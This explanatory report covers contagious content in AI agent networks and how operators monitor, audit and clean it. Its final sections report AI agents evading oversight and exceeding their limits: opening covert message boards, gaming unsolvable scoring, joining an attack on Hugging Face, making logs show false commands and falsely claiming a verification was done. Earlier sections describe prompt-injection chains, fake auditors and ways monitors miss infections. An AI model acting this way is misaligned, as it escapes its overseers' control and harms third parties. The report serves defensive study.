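Infected agents may be easier to question than agents with something to hide. In one meeting in *Mind Viruses*, the infected agent volunteered that its SOUL.md contained a protocol and asked whether the other agent wanted to see it. An auditor could simply ask such an agent which parts of its files it is supposed to pass on.

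### Looking inside the model

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for the peculiar style of their bred content, with its talk of echoes, nodes and protocols, in the activations of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The team used pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair asked the model to adopt and spread the same belief, but only one used the style. They averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction in the model's internal space.

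To see what the direction did, the researchers set up agents with a harmless passion, such as a love of books, and a single tool for messaging other agents. They asked each agent what it wanted to do while adding the direction to its activations. Both models contacted other agents substantially more often as the researchers added more of the direction, until Gemma's output became incoherent.

This suggests that the style itself makes a model more likely to spread ideas, but the researchers point out a confound. If the prompts in the peculiar style also asked more forcefully for ideas to be spread, the direction may represent that request, and the style may contribute nothing.

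The direction would also make a poor detector as it stands. Both prompts in each pair asked the model to spread a belief, so the direction separates two styles of infection rather than infected agents from clean ones. An auditor would need a direction built from infected and clean agents. The classifiers that Pulipaka and colleagues trained on activations ranked malicious documents well. However, those classifiers examined models that were reading a document at the time, while an auditor may have to examine an agent that saved the content days earlier.

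### When the fault is in shared memory

An auditor can correctly identify bad behaviour but blame the wrong cause. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical company in which three agents prepare financial reports using a shared store of documents. Someone uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy, and the agents follow it and put customers' ID numbers into reports to the board, against the company's rules. The company assumes that the model is misaligned and retrains it, but the violation comes back because the document is still in the store.

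Under the "Two-Pipeline Indistinguishability" theorem, any sequence of session logs from an agent whose shared memory contains a poisoned entry could also have come from a misaligned agent with a clean memory. An auditor who sees only the logs therefore can't be certain which kind of agent produced them. The theorem doesn't make the two causes equally likely, so an auditor who knew that poisoned memories were common and misaligned agents rare could still make a good guess.

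Ahad and colleagues argue more broadly that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned agent from a misaligned one, even with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or analysis of activations. Identical logs alone don't establish this, because two models can write the same words with different activations. An auditor could also disconnect the store and run the task again. The poisoned agent should then stop breaking the rule, while the misaligned one should continue.

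In 59 of 65 cases in the experiments, the agent identified the cause itself by citing the planted document as its authority in its written reasoning. A misaligned agent could invent such a citation, so the theorem still holds, but an auditor could look for the document in the store to determine whether the citation was real. An automated method that traced failures from the logs nevertheless attributed all 64 failures it examined to the model.

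The theorem does not apply if the auditor also inspects the agents' memory, which contains evidence that the logs lack. But reading the entries may not be enough. A safety classifier trained on memory poisoning let through 65 of 70 planted documents at every checkpoint, presumably because they read like real policies. Comparing the agents' behaviour with and without an entry is more informative, because it tests what the entry does. Counterfactual Composition Testing, which Ahad and colleagues developed, found the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms, while a method that looked only at the entries' content never found it.

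Self-spreading content would complicate such a test. The planted documents contained no request to pass them on, so the test had only one entry to find. If a store held ten copies of the same content, removing any one of them would not change the outcome, and a test that removed entries one at a time would clear all ten. An auditor would have to remove similar entries together. A positive result shows only that the entry contributed to the violation, since a more careful model might have ignored it.

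Knowing where each entry came from would help, but memory stores often lose that information. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing defence that labels text by its origin. The label disappeared in 101 of 110 cases when a document passed from one session to the next, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Attaching the label to the stored entry itself blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

### Agents that cleaned other agents

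In *Mind Viruses*, warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean their SOUL.md, acting as auditors without being assigned the role. One cleaned agent wrote a short account of its recovery that listed the tricks that had worked on it, credited the agent that had caught the problem, and told its future self to assume that its files could be compromised.

These cases are promising, but they were a side effect in a test of the warning, and Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how often they occurred. The infected agents also identified themselves by trying to spread the content, so the warned agents never had to search for them. A proper test would include infected agents that do not try to spread the content. It would check whether cleaned agents kept copies in other files and whether they stayed clean in later meetings. It would also count how often a warned agent persuades a clean one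 to delete legitimate instructions.

Another weakness of cleaning by persuasion is that if one stranger can talk an agent out of its instructions, the next may be able to talk it into new ones just as easily. The cleaned agent's notes even included advice to consult other agents when it was unsure about a decision, which helps only if those agents are clean.

### When the auditor catches the infection

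An auditor reads more infected text than most agents do, and prompt injection can work on it too. An infected auditor would be an unusually dangerous carrier. If it passed the content on in half its conversations, roughly the rate in the chain of meetings, it would infect about 500 agents in a round of 1,000 audits.

The obvious remedy is to isolate the auditing agent in the same way as a moderating model, with no tools, no memory of earlier audits and no output except a verdict. An infection could then corrupt only that one verdict. This follows from how an idea passes from one agent to the next, and it would be fairly easy to test.

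Bot-Mod already has some of this protection. Its questions come from a fixed bank, so an infected moderator couldn't add anything to them. The moderator model scores each answer by computing a probability, without writing any text. Claims of innocence misled only the opinion-giving version, which was free to weigh them, and this is partial evidence that the scoring method matters. But Al-Lawati and colleagues tested false claims of innocence, not answers written to infect the moderator.

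Isolation doesn't help with blind spots that the auditor shares with the agents it checks, so the operator needs an auditor built on a different model, preferably one that resists self-spreading content. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recognised and removed such content in its own identity file, would be a sensible candidate for auditing a network of Gemini 3 Flash agents. The operator would still have to test it on several kinds of content.

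Changing an auditor's model can also make it wrongly flag more clean agents. Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced Bot-Mod's moderator, Qwen3-8B, with two other models, refitting the system to each. It then wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean agents with Llama-3.1-8B and 35% to 40% with Mistral-7B. Using two different auditors can catch more infections, but it can also increase false flags. If each detects 80% of infections and they miss infections independently, together they detect 96%. But if each also wrongly flags 9% of clean agents, together they could wrongly flag about 17%.

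### Quiet and dormant infections

Bot-Mod first tells the agent that a moderator is reviewing it, which gives the agent a chance to change its behaviour. The requests in the chain of meetings were less revealing because they looked like normal work. An auditor could use similar requests, or copy the agent's files without telling it and read them elsewhere.

Unpredictable timing would also make it harder for an agent to tidy up before an audit, but it lets infections last longer. With regular audits every *T* days and an auditor that detects 80% of infections, an infected agent goes undetected for 0.75 × *T* days on average. If the audits come at completely random moments, still averaging one every *T* days, this rises to 1.25 × *T*, because some gaps are long and an infection is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. A compromise is to audit at one random moment within each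 period of *T* days, which gives an average of about 0.82 × *T* while still preventing an agent from predicting the exact time.

An infected agent can also look uninfected without hiding anything. Agents in the chain that had saved the content outside SOUL.md often overlooked it when they next started, yet some of them later infected others. Before then, such an agent's actions would look normal and its answers might too, so an auditor would have to read its files. The same is true of an agent whose memory holds a harmful entry that no search has yet returned.

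To find infections like these, an auditor could copy the whole agent, including its files, into an isolated environment and give the copy a range of realistic tasks. This would show how the agent behaves without putting the network at risk. It would take much more computing power than reading files, and it would still miss content that affects the agent only during tasks the auditor didn't try.

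## Monitors that watch a whole network for contagion

A contagion monitor compares many agents over time, so it can detect that forty agents have taken up the same custom within a week. A filter or an auditing agent would miss this, because a filter checks one item at a time and an auditing agent checks one agent at a time. The monitor can catch content that looks harmless in every single message, because the way the content spreads through the network may reveal it.

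### Signs that show up only across agents

One letter in praise of steam railways tells a museum very little. But an operator who could see the agents of every museum, insurer and shipping company might notice any of four signs:

- The same idea appears in agents that had contact, and in the order of their contacts. The insurer's agent takes up trains the day after the loans agent writes to it, and a shipping company's agent does so after hearing from the insurer's.
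- The copies lead back to one origin. Each agent that mentions trains had earlier read a message that did, and the trail ends at a single agent or document.
- A topic suddenly becomes common in one part of the network.
- Agents with different owners and different jobs save nearly the same note to memory.

All of these can happen without contagion. Forty agents might save similar notes because they all read the same announcement. The order of contacts helps distinguish the two cases, since an announcement can reach agents in any order while contagion has to follow the links between them. It helps less in a busy network, where every agent has recently heard from most of the others.

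Chance alone also produces alarms. Suppose 1% of agents mention trains on a normal day. In a group of 200 agents, two mentions would be typical. If agents chose their topics independently, the probability of twelve or more would be about one in a million. But a monitor that follows 1,000 topics in 1,000 groups makes a million such comparisons a day, so it would raise about one false alarm like this daily. Real agents don't choose topics independently, so there would be more false alarms than that.

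### From events to a response

A monitor works in five steps:

1. It collects events, such as messages, posts, file reads and memory writes, each with a time and the agent involved.
2. It builds a graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever A's output enters B's context.
3. It scores each agent, or each cluster of similar content, for how likely it is to belong to an outbreak.
4. It flags the cases with the highest scores.
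5. A person or the software responds, for example by holding back a flagged agent's messages.

Records of what agents read are easy to neglect, but a log of posts alone doesn't record which of a thousand possible readers opened a given post.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tracks timing, by giving each agent a separate point in the graph for every round of conversation. Arrows lead from each point to the same agent's point in the next round and to the points of agents that used its messages. An investigator can then see, for example, that an agent was clean in round two, read a certain message, and was infected in round three.

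A contagion score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studies agents that judge other agents' work and estimates how strongly the judges' preferences spread through a group. The average coefficient was 0.202. It was still 0.134 when coin flips replaced the judges' decisions, so about two thirds of the apparent contagion could have come from the procedure itself. An operator should run the same scoring on data without contagion, for instance by shuffling which agent read which message, and use the result to set the alarm level.

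### How one error takes over a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how a whole team of agents comes to believe a single false claim. The claim spreads because agents reuse each other's work. It contains no request to pass it on, so it isn't a memetic trojan, but the study is still useful here because it covers every step of the pipeline, from the graph to the response.

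In its graph, an arrow runs from agent *j* to agent *i* if *j*'s output becomes part of *i*'s context. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*, the coverage of a team of *n* agents is the average:

*S*(*t*) = (*s*₁(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

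The team has reached a false consensus once *S* stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. Coverage changes from round to round according to

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − *β* × *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over all the agents whose output *i* reads. *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one colleague who holds it, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. Xie and colleagues fitted a *β* of 0.37 for a team without a central agent. At that value, an agent that reads three colleagues who hold the claim has a 75% chance of adopting it in that round, compared with 37% if it reads only one.

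While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if *β* × *ρ* is larger than *δ*. *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom, much like the largest eigenvalue of the transmission matrix in the epidemic models. It depends on the team's layout: *ρ* is 9 if ten agents all read one another, but 3 if one central agent exchanges messages with nine workers that never talk to each other. The study's early measure of risk is *β* × *ρ* / *δ*.

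This measure is of limited use as an alarm. The fitted values of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, which means agents hardly ever dropped the claim, so almost any team with a loop in its communication would exceed the threshold. In a strictly one-way chain, *ρ* is zero and the measure indicates no risk, but a claim that nobody corrects can still reach the end of the chain. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. Coverage is better to monitor when an operator can estimate it.

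Researchers tested how far an error would spread in six programs for building agent teams by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the programs, every agent ended up adopting the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. In two programs with a central agent, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted in that agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

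The study also argues that errors become harder to reverse with time. When someone intervened at the second step, an average of 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. Intervening later therefore left more work to correct, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because that work would build up even if the agents had not become more resistant to correction.

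### A family tree for claims

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a lineage graph, which records earlier claims, their sources and whether the defence has confirmed them.

- It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones.
- It blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones and returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
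- It handles all other claims according to the operator's choice of mode. Speed mode forwards them with a label saying that they are unverified. Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or decide. Strict mode verifies them all.

If the sender keeps resubmitting a blocked claim, the software eventually removes the claim and sends the rest.

Xie and colleagues tested this on three programs, using false claims that were mostly made to look official or urgent. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own output, with AGrail, which checks whole messages, and with a guard that checks which agent may hand work to which.

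| Defence | Runs with no infection in the result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Hand-over guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
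| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

AGrail and the hand-over guard mostly avoided infected results by stopping the work altogether, which a count of infections alone would not show. The lineage graph also did worse in some settings than its averages suggest. In speed mode with LangGraph, only 58.3% of runs stayed clean when the false claim was presented as official policy.

Another test removed parts of the defence. When the software still detected bad claims but no longer blocked them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and this version used far more tokens than an undefended team. A monitor that raises alarms but cannot block messages may achieve almost nothing.

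The fact-checking part of the defence would be less useful against a memetic trojan, because neither a love of steam railways nor an invitation to share it is true or false. In speed mode, the defence would label both "unverified" and pass them along. The researchers also built their own knowledge base for checking facts, and a real network may have nothing comparable for most of what its agents discuss. The lineage graph, which records who said what first, is easier to reuse. An investigator can build one from old logs even if the defence wasn't running at the time.

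### Detectors that learn from the graph

Another family of monitors is trained to recognise compromised agents. The software turns each agent's text into a list of numbers and combines it with the lists of the agents it talks to. A small neural network then computes how suspicious the agent is. A sentence that would count as harmless from an agent with ordinary neighbours can therefore count as suspicious if the agent's neighbours have all begun to say it.

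Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained such a detector on conversations in teams of eight agents, with the attackers labelled. They then used it on teams of up to 80 without retraining. When the detector flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing links. After three rounds in the team of 80, 22.8% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers without the defence and 2.2% with it. The detector did worse against attacks through agents' tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share of compromised agents was higher with the detector than without it in all four team layouts.

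Labelled attacks are scarce outside the laboratory, and new attacks may not resemble them. For this reason, *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only on normal conversations. It creates artificial outliers by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents, then trains the detector to separate these agents from the rest. The trained detector rates an agent as more suspicious the less it resembles the other agents on average. In networks of 50 agents, the share of compromised agents after three rounds fell from 20.9% to 3.8%.

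Miao and colleagues also compared G-Safeguard, which trains on labeled examples, with BlindGuard, which doesn't use them. They measured how often each monitor rated a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean agent, where guessing would give 50%. G-Safeguard scored 94% to 100% on the types of attack it had trained on, while BlindGuard scored 60% to 94%. When they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on planted memories, it dropped to between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard scored 73% to 79%.

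BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, which is a problem after a large outbreak, because the clean agents are then the ones that differ. If infected agents resemble each other about as closely as clean agents do, clean agents will score as more suspicious than infected ones once more than half the network has the content. A detector of this type should therefore be most useful early in an outbreak.

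Most early detectors also looked only for the original attacker. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to recognise infected agents as well, which first answer correctly and then change to the attacker's answer. In one test that dealt only with the attackers, the infected agents kept spreading the false answers. The detector also uses the fact that an infected agent must have caught the content from a neighbour. If all the neighbours of a flagged agent look clean, either the alarm is false or the detector has missed a carrier among them. In networks of 50 agents, *INFA-Guard* reduced the share of compromised agents from 17.3% to 9.2%.

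*GUARDIAN* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) trains a neural network without labels to compress the record of a conversation and rebuild it. It then flags the agents and messages that the network rebuilds badly.

Yan and colleagues tested three of these detectors and their own under the same conditions, in randomly connected teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. A task counted as a success if most agents gave the right answer.

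| Defence | Needs labelled attacks | Compromised agents, prompt injection | Tasks that succeeded | Compromised agents, planted memories | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 55.0% | 45.7% | 53.3% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | 27.3% | 75.0% | 18.3% | 80.0% |
| GUARDIAN | No | 31.0% | 71.7% | 17.7% | 81.7% |
| INFA-Guard | Yes | 28.7% | 71.7% | 12.3% | 86.7% |
| PropGuard | Yes, from simulated attacks | 18.3% | 83.3% | 7.7% | 93.3% |

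All of them clearly helped, but the ranking is somewhat suspect because the researchers were testing their own system against its rivals. INFA-Guard left 17.7% of agents compromised by tool attacks in this comparison, while Zhou and colleagues reported 2.1% in a similar test. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model now.

More importantly, none of these tests involved content that included a request to pass it on, and none shows how often a detector would raise a false alarm in an uninfected network. In the BlindGuard tests, exactly three agents were compromised, and the software always flagged the three with the highest scores. In an uninfected network, the same rule would flag three clean agents every time it ran.

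### A thousand false alarms

Infections are likely to be much rarer in a large network than in these tests. In a network of 100,000 agents with 50 infected, a monitor that detects 95% of infected agents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 48 infected agents and about 1,000 clean ones. Only about 4.5% of the flagged agents would be infected.

If a reviewer needed ten minutes per case, one pass over the network would create about 175 hours of work. A second automatic check can reduce this. Suppose it detects 90% of the infected agents that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. About 43 infected and 20 clean agents would remain flagged, so about 68% of the flagged agents would now be infected. Reviewing them would take ten or eleven hours.

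The improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors. Many of the 1,000 clean agents will have been flagged for reasons that could also mislead the second check, such as a job that involves sending the same instructions to many colleagues. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the clean agents instead of 2%, only about 18% of the remaining cases would be real. The second check should therefore use different evidence. An auditing agent that reads the suspect's files would be a better choice than another model looking at the same messages.

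Two checks also miss more infected agents than one check does. About seven of the 50 go undetected, which is enough to keep an outbreak going if the reproduction number is above one.

The graph can help reduce false alarms in a way a filter can't, because it shows which agents have been exposed. Suppose investigators have confirmed one infected agent and expect that 10% of the agents that read its messages have caught the content. If they run the first check on those readers alone, about 91% of the agents it flags will be infected, compared with 4.5% if they run it on the whole network. The same check works better on the readers because infection is 200 times as common among them as across the network.

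### Which cases to look at first

Reviewers who can't examine every flagged agent can rank them with a simple priority score, which multiplies the probability of infection, the number of clean agents the suspect is likely to reach, and the harm that the suspect or those agents could do. An agent with a 60% chance of infection and two readers would expose 1.2 agents on average, while one with a 5% chance and 200 readers would expose ten. If the potential harm is similar, reviewers should examine the second agent first, even though it is less likely to be infected. Harm depends mostly on permissions, so an agent that can make payments or release software deserves attention even if few others read its messages.

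The evidence on spread supports reviewing the most widely read agents first. More than half of the infected assistants in the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* infected nobody, so reviewers who worked in random order would spend much of their time on agents that posed little danger to others. Waiting to see which agents spread the content would be too slow, since two of the three largest spreaders were infected within the first five time steps of runs that lasted up to 60. An operator can measure how widely other agents read an agent's work before any outbreak. This measure is imperfect because a little-read agent may write to one that many others read, so it should include at least the readers' own readers.

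Operators should also reserve some reviews for agents chosen at random. If reviewers examine only highly ranked cases, they will never learn what the monitor misses, and an attacker who knows the ranking could start with obscure agents.

### Cutting links, restoring memory and cleaning together

Cutting a suspect agent's links is the fastest response. G-Safeguard cuts only the outgoing links, so the agent can still read messages but can't infect other agents. BlindGuard also cuts the incoming ones. Either way, the team loses the agent's contributions. If the operator acts on a single check, most of the agents silenced will be clean. In the network of 100,000 agents, the operator would silence about 1,000 clean agents to stop 48 infected ones.

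Quarantine fits uncertain cases better, because the operator can release a flagged agent's messages if the second check finds nothing. The delay may matter little for a forum post but be serious for an agent that schedules hospital beds. The operator can limit this delay by holding only the messages that resemble the suspicious content.

Repairing an infected network preserves more of the agents' work than cutting links between them, but it takes more computation. PropGuard looks for the earliest infected point in the graph and corrects it by removing an instruction, cleaning a memory entry or rerunning a tool. It then replays every later step that depended on that point. In tests by Yan and colleagues with planted memories, 93.3% of tasks succeeded after repair and 85.0% after cutting links. With tool attacks, the figures were 96.7% and 86.7%. But the conversations in these tests lasted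 only three rounds. After a month, a replay might involve thousands of steps, and some steps, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of a clean agent and has a language model remove the malicious parts of infected agents' replies. Replacement suits a team of interchangeable agents, but the owner of a personal assistant would be unlikely to accept a copy of someone else's assistant and its memory. Editing the replies also doesn't change an infected agent's files, so an agent with malicious content in SOUL.md would start spreading it again as soon as the editing stopped.

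If an agent has lasting memory, the operator can restore a copy saved before the infection, which the graph helps to date. For example, if the agent first read the content on Monday and the monitor flagged it on Saturday, the operator would restore the copy from the Sunday before, and the agent would lose almost a week of legitimate notes. Removing only the suspicious entries would save those notes but risks leaving a reworded version of the content in memory. The operator could also restore the old copy and then add back later entries that pass a check, which takes more work but preserves more of the legitimate notes.

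Agents that infect each other have to be cleaned at the same time. Suppose 40 infected agents each infect one clean agent a day, and their owners can clean 15 a day. After the first day's cleaning, 25 infected agents are left. By the next morning they have infected 25 more, which makes 50, or 10 more than before the cleaning began.

A coordinated clean-up would start by pausing messages within the affected group to stop the infection from spreading. The owners could then clean the agents at whatever pace they can manage, remove the infected documents and shared memory entries, and add a warning to each agent's prompt before reconnecting the group. The group can't work together during the pause, so more work is lost with every agent included. Leaving agents out is also risky, because even two good checks missed seven of 50. It would make sense to include the close contacts of confirmed cases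 and to watch the whole group more closely for some time after. None of these studies tested such a clean-up on agents with lasting memory.

### When part of the graph is missing

All of this assumes that the monitor can see the whole network, but an operator usually sees only part of it. The chance of seeing every agent in a chain falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If each agent has an 80% chance of being visible to the monitor, independently of the others, the monitor sees both agents in 64% of contacts, and all five agents in a four-hop chain only 33% of the time. With half the agents visible, the figure for the four-hop chain falls to 3%.

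Some links are missing from the graph because nobody knew they existed. Wu and colleagues found that runs of mini-SWE-agent shared a network, but a graph built from the messages that agents were supposed to send would show no arrow between those runs. In Harbor, another system for testing agents, each project had its own network, and the same kind of direct connection failed. Closing such a path is more dependable than monitoring it.

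Operators of public sites often have another kind of partial view, in which they can see what an agent says but not what it reads or remembers. When Yan and colleagues restricted PropGuard to the agents' replies, the share of agents compromised through planted memories rose from 7.7% to 25.7%, and the share compromised through tool attacks rose from 7.3% to 23.0%. The replies alone often showed that something was wrong, but not where the problem had come from.

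When messages are encrypted, a monitor may still see which agents contact each other and how often, but it can't read what they send. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) argues that this is too little information to detect attacks in traffic between agents and their tools, because those attacks mainly change the content rather than the pattern of traffic. Self-spreading content might be somewhat easier to notice, since infected agents may write to more partners than before. Once someone has confirmed a case by other means, contact records also show which agents to check next.

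Contact outside the platform is even harder for a monitor to see. If a person emails an infected report to a colleague, the colleague's assistant can be infected with no visible contact between the agents. INFA-Guard's rule would then either dismiss a correct alarm, because the agent has no infected neighbour, or shift suspicion to an unrelated neighbour. A monitor with an incomplete graph should treat isolated cases differently. If several agents save the same unusual note with no recorded contact between them, they may share a source that the monitor can't see, and their owners could be asked what the agents had recently read.

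Operators could fill some gaps by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a text without revealing it. Two companies could learn that their agents had saved the same note without showing each other any notes. But changing one word of a text changes its whole ordinary fingerprint, so this method finds only exact copies and would miss content that agents paraphrase each time they pass it on. Comparing texts by meaning would catch more of that content, but the companies would have to reveal more about what their agents had written.

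## What has been seen in deployed and long-running agent networks

Real agent networks have so far produced clearer evidence of coordination than of contagion. In 2026, OpenAI's agents set up unauthorised message boards inside the company's systems and on public websites, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company. A self-spreading message passed through a group of agents on a live platform at Microsoft, but researchers had planted it.

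Agents coordinate when they share information that helps with goals they already have. In contagion, the content itself gives the agent a reason to pass it on. A warning against self-spreading ideas addresses only contagion, while closing an unauthorised channel stops both.

### A planted message at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models, and had weeks of conversation history. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, message one another, trade goods and send money. They also voted on each other's posts, and a low score restricted an agent's access to some tools.

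In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message presented as a game. It asked for private data from the owner's wallet and told the agent to forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The agents' owners paid for over 100 model calls.

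This was contagion, counting an agent as infected if it gave up the data and forwarded the message. But each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the reproduction number could not exceed one. If 90% of agents complied, the chain would reach ten agents on average. Six out of six is also compatible with a true compliance rate as low as 61%, at which the average chain would end after two or three agents. The agents also didn't need to save the message, so the test doesn't show that it would have outlasted a session.

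A monitor could have spotted this chain easily, because each time the message arrived, the receiving agent looked up a wallet and sent out a similar message. Microsoft Research proposes limiting the number of hops, which would have cut the chain short. But to count hops, the software has to recognise a forwarded message, and agents sometimes rewrite what they pass on.

In another test, researchers told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the second agent's set-up and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the request. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker, so a monitor that compared texts would have found no link. A record of who wrote to whom, and when,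 could still have led an investigator back to the first message.

### Borrowed reputation and false auditors

The researchers also got a trusted agent to post in the forum accusing another agent of suspicious behaviour, then nudged a few others to vote for the post and comment on it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The trusted agent wrote 108 of the comments, and others invented supporting evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

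The accusation spread even though it included no request to repeat it. Microsoft Research describes a cycle in which attention attracted more comments, and the comments made the claim look more credible. If that is right, agents on a forum may respond to how many others have joined in, unlike the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most of which adopted the goal after a single exposure. But the effect of numbers is still a guess, because the test had no comparison thread with hidden votes and comments. A monitor would have shown a sudden burst of activity on one topic, with a single account writing more than a third of the comments, but a warning about a real scam could produce the same pattern.

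In a third test, three fake agents with official-sounding names contacted other agents about an invented audit. Each named the other two as contacts who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to verify the request was asking the attacker. Some agents refused, including one that wrote "a chorus is not a credential", but many complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, with summaries, times and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, a change that configuration protection is meant to block.

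This is a problem for auditing agents, because if an operator teaches the agents on a network to answer an auditor's questions, an attacker can pose as the auditor. The agents therefore need a way to verify an auditor without asking their peers, such as a signature that the operator's software checks. Auditors also can't assume that what agents report is true. One agent in this test reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs had no record of it.

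A few agents on the platform grew more cautious. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The manifesto is the clearest example from this platform of an idea that spread without a researcher designing it, though the researchers' attacks had provoked the discussion. It would also trigger a false alarm in a contagion monitor, because many agents adopted similar wording from one source. An operator who quarantined it automatically would have removed a useful defence. It is unclear how useful the defence was, because Microsoft Research gives no count of refusals before and after the post.

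### The message board inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents there and found they could leave messages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face,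 a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, so they looked for a way to deceive the scoring software. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that software worked.

OpenAI had an early warning. Agents were already leaving messages in the store by 26 June, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. A security investigation began the next day, and OpenAI paused some evaluations. On 6 July, it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. New runs began on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating through the store again. OpenAI had worked on the flaw that gave agents administrator access, but agents could still leave messages using the ordinary permissions they needed to install software.

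The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, the plot went undetected for more than a week, which presumably means that OpenAI did not detect it in that time.

### What a monitor could have seen on the board

A monitor on the store could have detected that agents that only needed to fetch software were writing thousands of entries. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 25,000 of the messages sent by 13 July named a recipient, which is enough to map much of who was messaging whom. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have detected the board sooner, because one agent described it as a "covert mailbox among agents".

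Judging the messages one at a time would have been much harder. About 87% of the board's entries were fragments of encoded files, which are meaningless until reassembled. Most of the rest were strings of abbreviations. Agents often seemed to understand these at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. The investigators struggled to understand them without a lot of context. A moderating model from another developer might struggle too, which is a drawback of the usual advice to build the moderator on a different model.

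Anyone could also post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing messages, though one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking.

The transcripts were also less reliable as evidence, because in about 7% of them agents had made the record show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this trick, but they may have missed subtler uses.

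### Shared goals or infection?

The agents on the board were mostly coordinating. About 95% of them ran on one experimental model, and the many with unsolvable tasks already wanted the same thing before they met, so they had a reason to use the board without being persuaded to want something new. Still, some habits and beliefs did pass from agent to agent.

The best-documented custom is the personal mailbox. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the idea again because the main list had grown too long. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the pattern, explaining in its reasoning that it was following a new convention. A monitor that only counted mailboxes would have recorded the idea as spreading from the first agent to the second. The investigators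 could tell invention from copying only because they had the agents' reasoning.

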